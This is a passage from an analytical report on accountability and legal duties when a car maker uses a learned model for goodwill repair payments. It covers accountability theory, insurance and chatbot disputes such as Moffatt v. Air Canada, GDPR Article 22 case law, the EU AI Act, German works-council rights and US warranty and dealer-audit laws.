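Bovens thinks it is morally better to judge people by their actual contribution than by their formal position. He contrasts this with hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top answers for everyone below, and collective accountability, in which any member may have to answer for the whole group. Cutting the bonus of every assessor in a market because some of them accepted bad recommendations would be collective accountability. Bovens thinks collective accountability is appropriate only in special circumstances, such as in small bodies whose members decide together.

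Assigning responsibility by actual control has weaknesses too. Control takes work to establish, and after a mistake everyone benefits from having had as little of it as possible. Managers who expect to answer only for what they controlled may prefer not to know how the cost matrix works. To avoid rewarding ignorance, the company should treat control that someone could and should have exercised as actual control.

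The two approaches work best together. Before launch, the company names one owner for each part of the process, such as the guideline, the cost matrix, the selection of records, the automation limits and the assessors' workload. It also checks that each owner has the information, time, skill and authority to change that part. After a wrong payment, the investigation starts with the relevant owner, who can shift responsibility by showing that she lacked one of these. For example, an assessor might show that she had only 12 minutes per file, and the investigation would then move to the owner of the workload.

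Matthias points out that a manual gives the operator control by telling her what to expect. If the company tells assessors in plain words that the model does not read comments or attachments, an assessor who accepts a refusal without opening the invoice is responsible for that mistake. If the company never told her, she had good reason to think the model had used everything in the file, and whoever released the model without a warning bears more of the responsibility.

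### Four disputes over claims and refunds

Courts and regulators have faced some of these questions in other industries. The oldest of four well-known disputes concerns Colossus, a program that suggests how much an injury claim is worth. Each insurer tunes it, partly with its own past settlements, so two insurers can get different values for the same injury. In 2010, the American insurer Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to settle an investigation by state insurance regulators, who objected that it had not tuned the program consistently across its regions. Allstate also agreed to supervise the tuning more closely and to tell claimants that it might use such software.

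Allstate settled, and no court found that it had underpaid a particular claimant. The case is still instructive because the regulators looked at how Colossus was tuned. An adjuster who accepted a figure from Colossus could not have known that a colleague in another region would see a higher one for the same injury. The insurer controlled the settings and answered for them, just as a car maker should answer for its cost matrix.

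The litigation over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, is about whether staff could depart from its predictions. In 2023, families of patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the program to cut off care too early and pressed employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. If such a target applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would have left about five hours of leeway. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide.

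In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The plan documents said that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions, so the families could argue that the insurer had broken a promise. The judge did not decide whether it had. If the allegation about the target is true, the employees were formally in charge of decisions they had little power to change, and holding them responsible would make them a moral crumple zone.

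In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in 2022, Black homeowners alleged that the insurer's automated screening of claims subjected them to more delays and paperwork than white homeowners. They relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders because they could not inspect the software. In September 2023, the court dismissed part of the case but let the homeowners pursue a claim of discriminatory effect, which does not require proof that anyone intended to discriminate. As with nH Predict, the ruling decided only which claims could go forward. It did not establish whether the software treated anyone unequally or what part it played, though the courts may have decided more since.

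After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not grant reductions after travel, as another page of its website explained, and refused to refund him. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia issued its final decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It found that the airline had negligently misled him and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

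Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told the customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal did not need to know who had written or trained the chatbot, because it held the company as a whole responsible.

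### A customer without a claim

The insurance customers in these disputes could rely on their insurance contract or a law against discrimination. A customer who is refused goodwill usually has no such claim and no forum that can order a payment, even if a badly chosen cost matrix led the company to act against its own policy.

*Moffatt* is the closest of the four to goodwill, because a reduced fare for bereaved relatives is also a concession that the company designs and limits as it sees fit. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the consequences of a wrong statement, but did not order it to be more generous. A car maker might face a similar argument if its software told a customer that it would pay 50% of a repair and she went ahead with the repair because of this. A customer who only received a refusal could not use that argument.

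The research on BMW offers no comparable goodwill dispute, since it does not show that a learned model has refused a customer on its own. Such disputes may be rare however well a model works, because the sums are small compared with the cost of a lawsuit and the customer may never learn that a model was involved. A complaint is more likely to end with a letter from customer service than with a published judgment.

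A car maker that wants to be accountable to these customers therefore has to create the forum itself. It could let them ask for a second decision from an assessor who did not handle the first, has not seen the model's recommendation, and can change the payment. Her performance review should not depend on how much she pays out. This would meet Bovens's definition of accountability only if the company had to justify the refusal to her, she could question its reasons, and the company might face consequences. Her power to change the payment is one such consequence, but a less formal one, such as a critical report to senior managers who could act on it, would also meet the definition. Bovens also judges such arrangements by whether the organisation learns from them. If the second assessor finds that the guideline or the cost matrix caused the refusal, she should be able to send the case to the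 person responsible for that guideline or matrix, who then has to explain what will happen to the other requests it affected.

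## Which legal duties apply?

A company that is free to refuse goodwill for any reason still has legal duties when a model helps it decide. No law requires a manufacturer to offer a goodwill repair, according to *What Is a Manufacturer's "Goodwill" Repair, and Can It Be Trusted?* by Lawton Cates, an American consumer law firm. The firm adds that a manufacturer can withdraw an offer without legal consequences, though a customer who had relied on the offer might have an argument like Moffatt's against Air Canada. The duties come from laws that cover other matters, such as the customer's personal data, the employees who work with the model, the dealers who file the requests and other owners with the same fault.

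### When a refusal counts as an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It protects individuals, so a request from a limited company about a fleet car mostly falls outside it. The mileage and service record of a privately owned car are personal data if the manufacturer can link the car to its owner, which it usually can.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions that must all hold for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

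If a model refuses a request without an assessor's involvement, the first two conditions are easy to meet, but the third is doubtful. A refusal does not change the customer's legal position, because she had no right to the money, so the third condition is met only if the refusal affects her significantly enough.

The manufacturer has a weak defence if it argues that the payment was discretionary and that refusing it left the customer where she was. A bank that refuses a loan also leaves the applicant where she was, yet the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The customer may even be worse off than the loan applicant, who can try another bank.

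The amount probably matters. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities consider how far a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and for how long. Refusing the whole €2,053.12 bill from the earlier example could force some owners to sell the car. Paying 60% of the parts instead of 70% costs the customer €90 and is unlikely to count, and a payment in full should not count.

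A manufacturer's second argument is that the model assesses the car and not the person. The preamble describes decisions that evaluate a person's "personal aspects", such as behaviour or economic situation. That wording would support the argument if the model used only the car's age and the defect, but much less if it also used the service history, which shows how the owner looked after the car.

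If Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision unless an exception does:

- **The decision is necessary for a contract with the customer.** This fits goodwill badly, because the payment begins where the warranty ends, and assessors have long made these decisions without a model.
- **A law authorises it.** German law lets insurers automate a decision on a claim if they grant what the customer asked for, but that provision covers insurance contracts, not goodwill.
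- **The customer has explicitly consented.** The dealer could ask her when he files the request, but she needs a real choice, such as having an assessor judge it instead.

Under the first and third exceptions, she can also demand that a person intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.

BMW's published process largely avoids the problem because the rules can approve a request, but only an assessor can make the final decision to refuse one. Mattis Neiling, TU Berlin's data protection officer, describes a similar arrangement at his university, where software automatically matches students' fee payments and sends reminders, but only employees can remove a student from the register (Neiling (2025), in *Automatisierte Entscheidungsfindungen und ihre datenschutzrechtlichen Grenzen*). A car maker that also let a model refuse requests in clear cases would lose this protection and need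 either consent or a good argument that the refusals are not significant.

### The assessor who nearly always accepts

Having an assessor click "accept" may not be enough. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held, it told her her score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

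The Court did not accept that this took SCHUFA outside Article 22. It held that calculating a score is itself the automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in the law. The credit agency would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

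The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. A company can therefore break it even if no customer ever invokes it.

In a goodwill decision, a recommendation of 0% corresponds to the credit score, and the assessor corresponds to the bank. The comparison is good but not exact, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. A car maker usually runs the model and employs the assessor, so it can explain both the recommendation and the decision. The gap in legal protection that worried the Court is therefore smaller, but it would reappear if the car maker bought its recommendations from a software supplier that kept the method secret.

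A car maker could still lose on simpler grounds. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An assessor who has 12 minutes for a file that needs 20, and who must justify every override to her manager, may not meet that standard. If her review falls short, the decision is solely automated, even if the process diagram includes a human review step.

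Neither test comes with a percentage. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", a dependence that Verfassungsblog (2023) also points out in its commentary. That finding concerned refusals, so a company that looks only at its overall override rate could miss the problem. Suppose assessors respond to 1,000 recommendations like this:

| Recommendation | Number | Changed by the assessor | Accepted |
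|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 300 | 6 | 98% |
| Pay part | 400 | 120 | 70% |
| Pay in full | 300 | 24 | 92% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 85% |

When the model recommends a refusal, the customer almost always gets one, which is the pattern the Court considered. The overall acceptance rate of 85% obscures this pattern by suggesting that assessors use their judgement.

Assessors who judge every file carefully can also reach a rate of 98% if the model is nearly always right. The random sample of decisions that assessors make before seeing the recommendation can help show whether it influences them. If they refuse 97 of 100 requests that the model recommends refusing without seeing its recommendation, and 98 after seeing it, they mostly agree with the model independently. If they refuse 80 without it and 98 with it, the recommendation is changing the result for about 18 in every 100 of these customers.

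This would be useful evidence for a data protection authority, but it might not settle the matter. The Court looked at how strongly lenders relied on SCHUFA's score in practice, not at whether they would have refused the same people without it.

Neiling recommends that an organisation whose system fails his Article 22 checklist consider using it for decision support instead. He also warns that people readily accept a computer's suggestions, and that the organisation has to provide enough staff to examine individual cases. If staff don't examine the cases, switching to decision support changes little except the name of the process.

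### What an explanation must contain

A customer subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment. The contract would have cost her €10 a month (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

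The contract's price of €10 a month gives car makers some reason to doubt that goodwill payments are too small to count. At that price, it would take 17 years to reach the €2,053.12 in the goodwill example. Nobody asked the Court whether losing such a contract was a significant effect, so the case does not prove that small amounts count, but the low price did not prevent the Court from ruling.

Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told the customer it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

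The Court instead ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how, according to the judgment reprinted on the legal database BAILII. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step qualifies. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that its model is too complex to explain.

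The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation. For a goodwill refusal, it might read:

> We used your car's age, mileage, service record and defect code, and the share your dealer asked us to pay. Our software compares these with past decisions by our staff. It does not read your dealer's comments. If your service record had been complete, it would have recommended that we pay 50%.

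The customer can now look for the missing invoices or point out that the comment matters. The Court considers this the main purpose of the explanation, since nobody can contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. A company that sent her only a list of SHAP contributions would be taking a risk, because the list would not show her which correction would help.

The words "actually applied" also rule out invented reasons, whether they come from loan consultants or from dealers explaining a refusal by the model.

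It is less clear whether the explanation must mention the cost matrix. The choice of matrix can decide whether the customer is paid, so that choice seems to be one of the principles applied. The manufacturer would probably call the matrix a trade secret. If it does, the judgment requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she may see. A country cannot have a general rule that trade secrets always take priority.

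These rights to an explanation depend on Article 22. If an assessor has really judged the request, the customer cannot use *Dun & Bradstreet* to demand the logic of the recommendation. She can still ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes such as a wrong mileage corrected. The manufacturer must also be able to show that it handles her data lawfully, and must not keep the data longer than necessary.

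### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other laws. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 to state when companies may make automated decisions, and made clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped this idea early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council's first compromise text no longer included the changes to Article 22. EDRi is a digital rights group that opposed the changes and welcomed their removal. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The list of GDPR changes in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data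 protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not include Article 22.

None of this was law by then. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported the next day that negotiations would begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Article 22 and both judgments therefore still apply as described above. Even the Commission's original wording would have changed little for goodwill payments, since it widened the contract exception and a goodwill payment is not part of a contract.

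Other parts of the package could matter more. The Council wants to lighten the duty to inform people in low-risk situations. It would also let companies treat a request for data as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention", according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The *Digital Rulebook* gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. A customer who asks once why she received no payment would have no reason to worry.

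The package also covers training data. A car maker that trains a model on old goodwill requests needs a legal basis for using its customers' data. The most likely basis is its legitimate interest, which it has to weigh against the customers' interests. The Commission wanted the GDPR to say expressly that companies may rely on this basis for AI. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* reports that the Council kept the clause in February, moved it to the preamble in May and restored it in September. The clause might change little for goodwill, because data protection authorities already accept this basis for AI in principle, subject to case-by-case assessment.

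### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A goodwill model that learns from past decisions is an AI system under the Act, whereas BMW's older set of hand-written rules probably is not. Being an AI system does not make it high-risk, however. That depends mainly on whether its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses:

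| Purpose of the system | In Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets essential public benefits, for a public authority | Yes |
| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Yes, except to detect fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | Yes |
| Settling a motor or household insurance claim | No |
| Monitoring and evaluating employees' performance | Yes |
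| Deciding on a goodwill or warranty payment | No |

Goodwill decisions resemble several of these uses but do not match them, because a car maker is not a public authority and a contribution to a repair is neither credit nor insurance. The Act also treats some AI in regulated products, such as safety components, as high-risk, but a goodwill model is only used to decide who pays for the repair.

The row on employees would matter if the manufacturer added AI software to score its assessors from their overrides, speed and payments. That software would probably fall under Annex III, even though the goodwill model would still fall outside it. A plain count of overrides in a spreadsheet would not be AI.

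The requirements for high-risk systems include effective human oversight. People can also demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Neiling summarises this right as covering the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. It therefore applies even when a person makes the final decision, unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet*. A car maker could voluntarily offer its customers the same explanation, and would then not have to argue about whether its assessors' review was genuine.

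The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. The Council adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that plans to score its assessors with AI therefore has until December 2027 to prepare for these duties, though other laws already apply to such scoring.

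### German works councils

One of those laws is Germany's Works Constitution Act. Section 87 gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce such a device. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

Germany's Federal Labour Court has long applied the section to any device capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends, even though the text says "designed" to monitor. A log that stores each assessor's name, the payment she awarded and the model's recommendation meets that test. It does so even in shadow mode, when she cannot see the recommendation, because the company can already compare her decisions with the model's. The employer should therefore negotiate before the trial starts rather than waiting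 until the launch.

In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court found no right of co-determination under section 87 when an employer let staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts in a web browser, because the employer could not see when or how anyone used it. That reasoning does not carry over to an auditable goodwill system, because the company has to keep a log of its use.

The employer must also inform the works council in good time about plans to use AI in the work process and discuss the effects on employees with it. Since 2021, the law has assumed that the works council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, so the council does not have to prove this. If the employer fundamentally changes how assessors work or cuts a large number of their jobs, it may also have to negotiate a social plan to compensate employees for what they lose.

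These rights protect assessors, whose interests can conflict with those of customers. An auditor wants to know who accepted a recommended refusal after 40 seconds, while the works council may want no names in the log. The two sides could agree to replace names with codes and reveal a name only when a payment appears to break a written guideline. They could also agree to ban targets for override rates, which would help customers too.

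The works council has no say over how generous the model should be, because the cost matrix is a business decision, even if assessors have to defend the results. The German law applies only to workplaces in Germany, so a manufacturer with assessors in many national sales companies has to check the rules in each country.

### American rules on hidden repair programmes

In the United States, the laws most likely to apply to a goodwill model are the bans on "secret warranties" in a few states, including California, Connecticut, Virginia and Wisconsin. A secret warranty is a policy of paying for a known fault after the warranty has ended without telling all the owners, so that only those who complain loudly get a free repair.

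California's law covers "adjustment programs", in which a manufacturer extends its policy to pay some or all of the cost of repairing a condition that may substantially affect a vehicle's durability, reliability or performance. The manufacturer must write to the owners of all eligible vehicles within 90 days of adopting the program. It must also have a procedure for reimbursing owners who paid for the repair before they knew about the program. The law excludes safety and emissions recalls because other laws cover them.

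The law also excludes "ad hoc" adjustments that a manufacturer makes case by case. Goodwill has traditionally fitted this exclusion well, because an assessor judged each request.

A payment is harder to call ad hoc when software makes it every time. Suppose 400 owners of cars with the same gearbox ask for help and 390 receive full payment, while another 5,000 owners don't know that the manufacturer pays. If business specialists had written a rule to pay for this gearbox up to 100,000 km, the rule would look very much like an adjustment program. A fixed rule is more likely to be treated as one than a learned model is, because the rule shows that someone adopted a policy.

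A manufacturer that uses a model could argue that it never committed to paying anybody and that the software only predicts what an assessor would do in each case. An owner who paid for her own gearbox could reply that the company knew the result and chose to automate it. How a court would decide is uncertain. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by regularly searching its payments, on which it has better data than any regulator, for defects where it pays almost everyone, and having a lawyer decide whether it must write to the other owners.

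### Limits on auditing dealers

A manufacturer may discover from its records that a dealer has been choosing defect codes for their effect on the payment. In many states, it cannot simply take the money back, because franchise laws protect car dealers and restrict how manufacturers audit them.

Florida allows a manufacturer to audit warranty, maintenance and other service-related payments only during the 12 months after it paid the claim. This limit also applies to payments under a manufacturer's own programmes and policies, so it probably covers goodwill. California gives manufacturers nine months to audit warranty claims, and they can charge an approved claim back to the dealer only for certain reasons, such as fraud, improper repairs or a material failure to follow reasonable paperwork rules. Whether a warranty provision like California's covers goodwill depends on the wording of each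 state's law.

The time limit affects how often a company should monitor its model. A company that reviews dealers' defect codes once every 18 months will find some patterns too late to recover any money in Florida. A quarterly review would leave at least nine months to investigate. The limits also protect honest dealers. Without them, a manufacturer with a new model could rerun five years of old requests and demand repayment wherever the model would have recommended a smaller payment.

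### American rules on AI in insurance claims

Insurers face more direct regulation, because they owe the money. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. About half of the states have since issued it in some form. The bulletin states that decisions made with AI must comply with existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices, and that each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI, including systems bought from others. Regulators can ask to see the documents.

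Some states go further. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in a way that unfairly discriminates on grounds such as race or sex, and it covers claims as well as prices. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision. The nH Predict dispute described earlier involves much the same concern.

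A car maker's goodwill payments fall outside all of these rules because they are not insurance. The company should be more careful with extended service contracts, because a customer who has bought one is owed the repairs it covers, and many states regulate such contracts separately. If the company ran those claims through its goodwill model, it would be using a model trained on discretionary payments to decide which repairs it is obliged to cover.

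The table below gives the position at the end of 2026:

| Duty | Who bears it | Does it reach a car maker's goodwill model? |
|---|---|---|
| Not to make significant decisions by machine alone without an exception (GDPR, Article 22) | The company that decides, or one whose score largely determines the decision | Possibly, for refusals and large reductions that no assessor genuinely judges |
| To explain an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | The same company | Only if Article 22 applies |
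| To give customers their data and correct mistakes (GDPR) | Any company that holds the data | Yes, for individual customers in the EU |
| High-risk duties (AI Act, Annex III), from December 2027 | Developers and users of listed systems | No, but probably yes for AI that scores assessors |
| To agree monitoring technology with the works council (Germany) | The employer | Yes, where there is a works council and the log identifies assessors |
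| To tell all owners about a repair programme (California and a few other states) | The manufacturer | Possibly, if the model or a rule pays for the same fault almost every time |
| To audit dealers only within a time limit (many US states) | The manufacturer | Often, depending on whether the state's law covers goodwill |
| To govern AI in claims and avoid unfair discrimination (US insurance rules) | Insurers | No |
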